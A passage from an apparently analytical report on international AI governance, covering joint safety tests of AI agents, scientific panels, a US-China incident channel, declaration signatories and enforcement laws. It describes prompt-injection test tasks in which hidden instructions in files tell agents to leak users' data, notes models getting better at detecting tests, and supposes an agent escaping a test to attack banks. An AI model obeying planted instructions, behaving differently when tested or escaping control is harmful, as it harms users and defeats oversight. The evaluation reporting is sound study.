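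The network's first guide to testing, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It advises them to grade every model the same way but allows different prompts if the aim is to measure the best each model can do.

The guide does not cover tests of AI agents or attempts to break a model's safeguards. It also leaves out studies of how much a model helps people with a task and how likely it is to behave in a certain way. Assessing the Seoul ministers' two examples of severe risk requires these studies, because one example was about help with weapons and the other about a model's propensity to evade oversight. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret tests, although the network had planned shared approaches to this in 2024.

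Automated tests are still a sensible place to start, since new evaluators will probably run them first. The network's next guidance will cover agents in particular, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### The joint test of AI agents

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, and a larger group tested hacking skills and safety in ten languages in February 2025. According to the European Commission, the third test, on agents, came out at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. It was the largest, but the United States did not take part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published test.

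*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the third test. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes tested two agents but did not publish the models' names. Model A was a larger model with secret weights, and Model B was a smaller open-weight one.

Each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. It could use simulated tools, which kept the test from causing harm outside it. There were three kinds of task:

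- The user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
- The user made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent passed if the hidden instruction failed.
- The user made a harmless request that was risky to carry out. For instance, one of the tweets that the agent had to post contained a password. The agent passed if it left the password out or asked what to do.

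Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure, so an agent could not pass the whole test by refusing everything.

Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35% and averaged about 23%. The best results in the previous joint test, which used ordinary conversations, were around 99%. The two tests used different models and tasks, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that safeguards work less well when a model can take actions.

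In English, the agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. A low pass rate can therefore mean that an agent is dangerous, incompetent, or both.

Incompetence can also make a model look safe. Model B did eight percentage points better in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information. The Canadian team, which analysed the Farsi results, suspected that this was because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

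### What the test showed about comparing methods

The institutes cared more about testing methods than about the two agents' scores. One question was whether AI models could replace people as judges, which would make large tests much cheaper. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the earlier language test, had recommended trying several judge models and prompts. In the third test, two models judged the agents' behaviour, and the institutes compared these judgements with those of human reviewers.

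The better of the two AI judges disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. A government that relied on AI judges could therefore underestimate the danger, especially in languages with few other tests.

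Human reviewers also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The report also contains two figures for Model A's pass rate in English, 60% from the French team and 57.1% from the Canadian team. With only 156 tasks, chance could move a pass rate by about eight percentage points in either direction.

Britain led a second part of the exercise, on hacking. The British, Australian and EU teams ran two open-weight models on two existing sets of puzzles, one with 40 tasks and one with 79. They changed one setting at a time, such as the tools available or the limit on how much text a model could produce. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. Most changes made little difference, and doubling the text limit produced almost no extra solutions.

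The number of attempts mattered too. Each model had ten tries at every task, and for about half of the tasks in the larger set, a model succeeded on some tries and failed on others. If a model can solve a hacking task one time in five, a tester has a 20% chance of seeing it succeed in one try and an 89% chance of seeing at least one success in ten. An attacker may need only one success, so a ten-try test is closer to the real danger.

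Faults in the tests also affected the scores. The instructions for one task named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of technical faults appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Some of those failures may have made the models look less capable than they were.

Governments would therefore have to agree on the tasks, the number of attempts and the judges before a common risk threshold could mean the same thing in every country. The exercise showed them which of these choices to settle first, but it could not guide a decision about any product because the institutes did not name the models.

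### Who controls the tests

Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three.

Kenya's role grew. It translated and reviewed answers in Kiswahili for the second test, and for the third it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own methods. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable, and the Kenyan participants, who were best able to notice these errors, had little control over the scoring.

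Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in a test does not give a country the ability to run one. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The published records do not show whether Kenya wanted a larger role, and national income cannot fully explain its role, since Canada was in a similar position. Dividing the work can also be efficient, because ten institutes do not each need to build the same software.

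The network's weakness is that membership does not give any member, rich or poor, the right to test unreleased models. An institute can test one only if the developer agrees or a national law requires access.

### The International AI Safety Report

After governments backed an independent scientific report at Bletchley, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The first full edition came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. The field moves too fast for a yearly report, so the team also published two short updates in October and November 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

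More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. About 30 countries and international organisations, including China, have nominated members to an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers have the final say over the content.

The member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve the summary of each major report line by line. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. The AI report is quicker and gives scientists more freedom, but its ties to governments are looser. The United States, where most leading developers are based, had nominated a panel member for the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 edition, which was still published.

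The 2026 edition can settle what the published evidence supports. It found, for example, that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how it will behave in use, and that models had become better at detecting when they were being tested. A minister who claims that current tests can prove a model safe would have to explain why the report's experts are wrong.

On other questions, the evidence is too thin for the International AI Safety Report to give an answer. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. The report can record that decision, but only careful studies with real people could show how much help the models give. It also relies largely on what companies publish, and it was finished months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

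The report makes no policy recommendations. Leaders said in the Seoul annex that they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". A government can therefore agree with the whole report without changing its policies.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel and a forum for governments. UN members had promised both in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The two bodies' mandate covers only civil uses of AI.

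The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The secretary-general proposed the members and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel assesses existing research in a yearly report, which should inform policy without prescribing it. It can also publish shorter briefs, such as the one on loss of human control that appeared on the day of the Call for Control.

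The panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio helps to lead both. The shared leadership may prevent needless contradictions, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. The panel's advantage is its mandate from the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. Its funding is less secure, because the resolution relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions while the UN is cutting its budget.

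The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs. All governments could attend, as could companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents this as the first time every country has had "a seat at the table". The proposed themes included AI's social and economic effects, the gaps in capacity between countries, and safe and trustworthy AI.

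Governments hold discussions at the Dialogue but do not negotiate commitments there. Under the resolution, its outcome is a summary by the co-chairs, which, like the British chair's summary of Bletchley, does not bind governments. The next session is due in New York in 2027, the year the UN plans to review the Global Digital Compact.

The Dialogue may still be valuable for countries outside the safety institutes' network. India used the Geneva meeting to raise the Global South's capacity gaps, and a small country that no summit host would consult on a draft can do the same. But the Dialogue has no testers, and the panel can only study evidence that others have produced.

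### The channel between Washington and Beijing

ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported on 21 September that the United States had proposed the incident channel. Within a week, the two governments agreed to it at the Washington summit. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes it in one sentence as a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The sentence does not define an incident or set a time limit for reporting one.

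Such a channel could be useful even between rivals. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and starts breaking into Chinese banks. Officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A quick warning, with technical details to help the banks stop the agent, could prevent that. Neither side would have to trust the other's intentions, but each would have to be willing to admit an embarrassing failure. The American government would also first have to hear of the escape from the company running the test.

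US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the related dialogue to go further. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Donald Trump had been more guarded in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quoted him as saying of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up." His reason was that the United States was ahead. The two positions are compatible if officials share only test methods, although a good test can reveal what its designers know about dangerous abilities.

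By 16 November the channel was not yet working. Officials were relying largely on direct contact between senior people, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA. Such contact can fail in an emergency, when the right official may be asleep or unwilling to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

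Trump and Xi Jinping met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted. Neither report mentions the channel starting.

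The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China. He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The two sides also described their understanding on human control differently. Bessent described an agreement on military decisions, but Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Xi had accepted a narrower but clearer principle in November 2024, when he and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

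Governments have previously accepted a firmer duty to warn one another. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that obliges its parties to report nuclear accidents whose effects may cross borders. The United States and China are both parties, but neither has announced a comparable duty for AI incidents. Trump and Xi should have another opportunity to agree on one at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

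## Who signed, who refused, and how the declarations compare

The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only AI summit declarations that both the United States and China have endorsed. The number of governments endorsing a declaration ranges from nine to ninety, and published counts for the same text often differ.

### How to count the signatures

Counts of signatories differ mainly because people treat organisations, duplicate entries and late signatories differently. The safest method is to start from an official list, remove organisations, companies and duplicates, and note the date. Attendance is a poor guide to how many countries signed. The Paris Statement opens by mentioning participants from over 100 countries, but little more than half that number signed it.

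The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

At Seoul, ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration. The same ten and the EU had taken part in the Bletchley session on safety testing. The next day, 27 countries and the EU endorsed the ministers' statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had been on the original Bletchley list but were not among the 27, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreements, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

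The Paris Statement, from the AI Action Summit, has the most confusing list of signatories. The French presidency's copy numbers 58 countries but lists Estonia twice, as 15 and 16, so there are 57. Fifteen organisations follow, including the United Nations and the company Hugging Face. One entry is the European Commission "and the 27 member states", all of which are already listed by name.

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries as signatories, BusinessCloud 60, and TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) 61. The last figure may include the first three organisations on the list. Some counts may also include late signatures, since Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters reported in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* that the Élysée thought more countries could join in the hours after the event.

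India's foreign ministry lists 92 endorsers of the New Delhi AI Impact Summit declaration: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Early accounts gave either 86 countries or 88 endorsers, which agree if the 88 includes the two organisations. Brookings wrote that the United States joined 91 countries and organisations, which also makes 92.

Endorsements rose from 57 countries in Paris to 90 in New Delhi. Forty of the 90 were new, but seven countries that had signed in Paris did not endorse the New Delhi text: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican.

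The September 2026 Call for Control had 22 names at its launch. Two were Finnish and one was the president of the European Commission, so the names represented 20 countries and the Commission. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reported 22 countries. A day after the launch, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined or the count included Finland twice.

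The two official lists of signatories to the Paris Declaration of November 2026 differ. The Prime Minister of Canada names six governments and ten companies, while the Government of the Netherlands names nine of each. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are only on the Dutch list, and the Japanese company Sakana AI is only on the Canadian one. The Dutch list was published later, so nine is the better figure for governments. News reports published after the Dutch list may still use the older count, as Stanciuc did several hours later.

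### Where the four powers stood

| Text | United States | United Kingdom | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes (host) | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Yes | Yes (co-chair) | No | No |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Yes | Yes (co-chair) | No | Yes |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes (co-chair) |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (host) |
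| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The San Francisco Declaration is the American-led text on supply chains, so the last row is not evidence of support for safety rules. Of the four, only Britain signed either of the two autumn texts about safety, and it signed only the one in Paris.

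The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted that France and Japan were also absent from the Call at its launch. Both signed in Paris seven weeks later. A government missing from a list on its first day may therefore just be undecided or prefer another text.

China endorsed the Bletchley text, which addresses catastrophic harm more directly than any other summit declaration, but then endorsed neither of the Seoul texts, so its record does not fit a simple split between safety and development. India accepted the ministers' plan on risk thresholds, so its later emphasis on access did not come from refusing to discuss severe risks.

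### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

The American government did not immediately explain why it had not signed the Paris Statement, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The usual explanation comes from Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that he warned too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that he wanted policies for growth to come before safety.

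Vance's speech was about regulation in general, and the statement contained no rules for companies. In one passage, however, participants reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI governance, and a year later the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. That vote makes the passage a plausible reason for the refusal, but Vance did not mention it in his reported remarks.

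Britain gave different reasons for not signing. A government spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security, according to HCAMag. BusinessCloud reported that the text did not reflect Britain's "policy positions on opportunity and security". Downing Street said it would sign only what was in the national interest but did not specify which passages it objected to, according to OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

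Britain objected that the declaration was too vague on governance, while the Trump administration thought there was already too much international governance. No single redraft would have met both objections, even though the two refusals looked like a joint protest. Britain also said it agreed with much of the declaration, and it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it probably did not refuse because sustainability was included.

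### What changed before New Delhi

A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Brookings read the American decision as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. But the Paris Statement was also non-binding, so legal form cannot explain why the United States refused it and accepted the New Delhi declaration.

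The differences in content are a better explanation. The Paris Statement mentions the UN panel and dialogue, market concentration, human rights law and gender equality, none of which appear in the New Delhi text. Governments promised in New Delhi to work on a shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration and once in the Paris Statement.

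By then, a declaration about spreading AI to everyone also suited American trade policy. According to Brookings, the Trump administration used the summit to promote a programme for exporting American chips, cloud services and models. Partner countries' own AI firms could join the export packages, public lenders would help finance them, and a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps would help countries use the technology. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, presented American technology as a route to "strategic autonomy" for independent countries.

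Britain's change of position is harder to explain. The New Delhi text does not contain the word "governance", and governments there recognised the importance of security in AI systems without discussing threats to national security. For the reasons it gave in 2025, the British government should have refused again. Refusing may have been more awkward this time, because Britain would have been the only G7 country not to endorse the text, which even the United States had endorsed. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 focuses on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which is much closer to what Britain had asked for.

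### The texts compared

| Text | Endorsers | Missing from the four powers | Strongest safety clause | Strongest concentration clause | Deadline | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | None | "Resolve to support" a network of safety research | Welcome help for developing countries to build AI capacity | None | None |
| Seoul leaders, with annex | 10 countries and the EU | China, India | "Shared ambition" to develop a network for safety science | Call for cooperation to bridge AI divides | None | Intend to "report progress", to no named body |
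| Seoul ministers | 27 countries and the EU | China | Plan to develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds | Committed to "facilitating access to AI-related resources" | Before the Paris summit | None |
| Paris Statement | 57 countries and 15 organisations | United States, United Kingdom | "Will keep addressing" risks to information integrity | "Avoiding market concentration" | None | None; later meetings are to "follow up" |
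| New Delhi | 90 countries and 2 organisations | None | Recognise the importance of security and the Trusted AI Commons | Recognise the importance of affordable AI resources | None | None |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission, at launch | All four | Ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment | Oversight "without widening the gap" in access | None | Ask states to explore an institution that could enable verification |
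| Paris Declaration | 9 governments and 9 companies, on the Dutch list | United States, China, India | "Strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Developers to work on "independent oversight" | None | National authorities and outside evaluators, for companies only |

Only the Seoul ministers set a deadline for a task. The Paris Declaration of 2026 is firmer on testing than the texts from Bletchley or New Delhi, so the safety clauses did not weaken steadily. The concentration clauses are no firmer even in the texts from smaller groups.

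### Does wider support mean weaker wording?

The New Delhi declaration has the most endorsers and some of the weakest clauses, which suggests that hosts use vague language to attract signatures. Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between an agreement's breadth, meaning how many states join, and its depth. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined depth as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little, so a perfect compliance record may be a sign of a shallow agreement.

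Suppose five governments are willing to require 60, 45, 30, 10 and 0 days of outside testing before a company releases a frontier model. If all five must accept one rule, it will require no testing. The first four could agree on 10 days, and the first three on 30. But if most frontier developers are based in the country that wants no testing, the 30-day rule won't cover most frontier models. A stricter agreement among fewer governments may therefore reduce the danger less than a weaker agreement among more of them.

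The five questions for reading a declaration give a rough way to test the trade-off. Each score below is for the text's highest-scoring clause about the governments' own conduct, whatever its subject.

| Text | Governments, excluding the EU | Best clause | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Declaration | 9 | Protected channels for whistleblowers | 3 |
| Seoul leaders | 10 | A network for safety science | 3 |
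| Call for Control | 20 | Exploring an international institution | 1 |
| Seoul ministers | 27 | Proposals on risk thresholds | 4 |
| Bletchley | 28 | Support for a research network | 2 |
| Paris Statement | 57 | Starting the UN panel and dialogue | 3 |
| New Delhi | 90 | Working to foster shared understanding | 2 |

Texts with wider support do not always have weaker wording. A group of 27 backed the highest-scoring text, while a group of 20 backed the lowest-scoring one. Seven texts are too few to establish a pattern, and a stricter reader might change several scores by a point.

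The scores also measure how clear a promise is, which is different from depth. The Paris Statement gets three points because anyone can check whether the UN panel and dialogue exist. But UN members had already promised both in September 2024, so most signatories were repeating a promise. That clause had almost no depth as Downs and colleagues define it.

The New Delhi declaration fits the trade-off best, since all four powers endorsed it and it requires almost nothing of them. The Bletchley summit is a second case because two groups of different sizes met there within two days. All 28 countries accepted the general declaration, but the plans to invest in testing frontier models came from a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, which did not include China or India, according to the UK government's statement on that session.

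Bletchley is also the most common counterexample, since both the United States and China agreed there that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. That was a diplomatic achievement, but agreeing on a danger is much easier for a government than agreeing on a remedy. The countries kept separate policies, so Bletchley shows that rivals can jointly describe a risk in strong language, but not that they can accept a deep commitment.

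The Seoul ministers' statement is a bigger problem for the theory. It had only one fewer country than the Bletchley declaration, yet the ministers accepted a much more precise task and a deadline. China's absence may have made this easier. If so, which countries take part matters more than how many. But there is no public evidence that China objected to thresholds, and Chinese scientists had joined Western ones in proposing red lines two months earlier.

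Pressure from reluctant governments does not explain the weak wording of the Paris Statement either. If the United States and Britain had been holding back a stronger text, their refusal to sign should have freed the others to write one. Instead, the safety paragraph stayed as vague and weak as it had been in the January draft.

The Call for Control helps to explain how a declaration can have few signatories and still be weak. Few countries had endorsed it at the launch, but its organisers wanted many more and made concessions to governments that had not signed. Finnish president Alexander Stubb told Politico that he hoped the United States and China would join, according to InfoCom. He preferred an institution within the UN modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left its form open to avoid some governments' reservations about the UN. He and Norwegian prime minister Jonas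 Gahr Støre also decided not to ask for a slowdown or a pause in AI development.

It is hard to tell how much the number of endorsers affects a declaration's strength, because politics changed at the same time. The strongest clause dates from May 2024, when Joe Biden's administration supported work on AI safety and Britain and South Korea chaired the summit. By February 2025 the number of endorsers had risen, but the American president, the host country and the agenda had also changed.

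OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed the Paris Declaration, although the US government did not. The declaration therefore covers some leading American developers even though only nine governments back it. This partly avoids the trade-off, but only for companies that choose to join.

### Starting small and adding members

In a second paper, from 1998, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a group can avoid much of the trade-off by starting with the states that want the most cooperation and admitting others later. The founders set a demanding standard that newcomers have to accept. Støre seems to have had something similar in mind for AI. He thought the G7 and G20 could be more focused forums than the UN, according to InfoCom, and wanted both more involved.

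Some governments have joined AI declarations after their release without changing the text. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late without reopening its wording. The official count for the Paris Declaration rose from six governments to nine within a day, and the promises stayed the same. Neither declaration required much, so the new signatories had little to accept.

The summit series as a whole works differently, because each host writes a new declaration. The larger groups in Paris and New Delhi could sign without accepting the Seoul ministers' plan. Governments that had endorsed the plan could also sign the later declarations without saying whether they still supported it.

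## How the commitments are enforced, and what would make them checkable

A government that breaks a summit declaration faces no penalty under it. Nobody has the right to inspect what it has done, it doesn't have to report to anyone, and no secretariat keeps a record of its promises. Pressure to keep them has to come mainly from publicity, voluntary reporting and national law.

### What the texts themselves provide

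A few of the texts include plans for reporting, a weak substitute for enforcement. In the annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration, governments said they intended to "report progress" but didn't say to whom. Ministers at the same summit resolved to support further scientific reports on AI risk, but these assess the technology, not whether governments have kept their promises.

The Paris Statement, in the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, lists other upcoming events where participants could "follow up on our commitments": a summit in Kigali, an ethics forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit. Each had its own organisers and guests, and the participants didn't ask any of them to check anything. At the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, governments only looked forward to "continued cooperation" in turning their aspirations into action.

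The autumn 2026 texts go a little further. The leaders behind the Call for Control suggested exploring an institution that could "enable verification", and the Paris Declaration relies on national authorities and outside evaluators to check companies. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the Paris commitments. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the declaration's content but said it would never work without regulators and people "to do the follow-ups".

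Governments could arrange follow-up without agreeing to penalties. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, countries must report on their progress every two years, but the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish them. The summit declarations do not require countries to report on their progress.

### Publicity and the next summit

Journalists, campaigners and members of parliament can check whether a promise was kept and embarrass whoever broke it. When 60 British parliamentarians complained about Google's late safety report, the company at least answered. Governments have been harder to embarrass. Before the Paris summit, Transformer pointed out that the draft statement ignored the plan on severe-risk thresholds, and the hosts still left it out. Few voters have heard of that plan, so governments risk less by dropping it than companies do when they break a promise and can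 lose customers and staff.

Each summit would be the obvious place for governments to review the promises they made at earlier ones. They did so once in a small way, when ministers in Seoul noted that the interim scientific report backed at Bletchley had come out. Participants in Paris noted the earlier voluntary commitments but didn't say whether anyone had kept them. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention any earlier summit.

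Summit hosts have little reason to organise a review of past commitments. Each wants its own theme and a long list of signatures, and publicising participants' failures would help with neither. Governments also change between summits, so a minister may be asked to account for a promise that a political opponent made.

Switzerland says it wants to build on all four earlier summits when it hosts the next one in June 2027. It aims to establish "stable and effective processes" for discussing AI governance, according to Rediff. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its first priority is AI as a source of innovation and prosperity, and its second is the conditions for developing and using AI responsibly. The government expects to spend almost 6 million francs on the summit and has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge, according to ICTjournal's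 *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Sponsors are to have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

The plans described in these two accounts do not include a review of past promises. "Stable processes" could mean a permanent secretariat that collects progress reports, or just a schedule of further meetings.

The UN Human Rights Council in Geneva already runs a review that could be a model for checking AI promises. It examines every UN member's human rights record about once every five years. Other governments make recommendations, and the government under review has to say which it accepts. The recommendations are not binding, but every member took part in the first three rounds. The United States then failed to appear for its review in November 2025. A similar review of AI promises would probably get most governments to explain themselves, but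 it couldn't compel the United States, which has the most leading AI developers, to take part.

### Voluntary reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies and the EU, has the most developed reporting system. In 2023 it adopted a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD runs the reporting. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, organisations answer questions based on the code's 11 actions, on subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting.

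The system started in February 2025, and the OECD announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency* that 19 organisations had reported by April. By late November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports from a little over 40 organisations, with 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. The list does not include Meta, xAI, Mistral AI or any Chinese organisations.

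The total is weak evidence about frontier AI, because most of the organisations do not build frontier models. They include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

In May 2026 the OECD introduced a simpler version, designed partly for small companies. More than 50 organisations promised to use it, according to the OECD (2026), which encouraged them to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis. By late November, only 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those without one. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so they can still submit, but the shortfall shows how easily organisations can fall behind on even a promise to fill in a form.

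The OECD does not review or verify the reports before publishing them, and taking part does not certify that an organisation follows the code. The OECD also tells organisations to leave out confidential information, which probably excludes much of what an outsider would need to judge a dangerous model, such as detailed test results or known weaknesses in its safeguards. A careful developer and a careless one could therefore submit very similar reports.

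The reports are still useful for comparison. Every participant answers questions about the same subjects, so readers can see who avoids a subject, or who described a practice in 2025 but doesn't mention it in 2026. A company that makes a false public statement also takes a legal risk in countries where regulators can punish deceptive business practices.

### National laws that make promises compulsory

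Governments that want binding rules have mostly had to write their own. Canada is an example. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September 2026 that the country was working with others on AI safety rules, and Prime Minister Mark Carney had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. But when reporters asked whether Canada was leading internationally, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, including planned rules for chatbots (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

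Several laws now require frontier developers to do some of what companies promised in Seoul:

| Law | In force | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
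| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, but incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace period for fines | Safety duties above 10²⁶ operations | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

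For a company with a yearly turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion in Europe and about ten seconds' worth of turnover in Korea.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, California's law sets a deadline for safety reports. A large developer in California must now publish a summary of its risk assessments, including any role outside evaluators played in them, by the time it releases a new frontier model. If it changes its safety framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

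The Californian law also makes it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework. This gives voluntary documents legal force, but the developer still chooses its thresholds, and a company with a vague framework faces less legal risk than one with a precise framework. A regulator therefore needs clear text as well as the power to impose fines. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said its framework's wording was ambiguous.

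The EU's AI Act gives officials more control. The European Commission can demand documents, have experts evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet their obligations. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. The Commission has been able to impose fines for only a few months, and South Korea's grace period has not ended, so officials have had little time to enforce these laws.

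The American state laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration prefers voluntary agreements, and on 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one at the White House (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Courts cannot enforce the accord, so a company would not break any law by dismissing its auditor.

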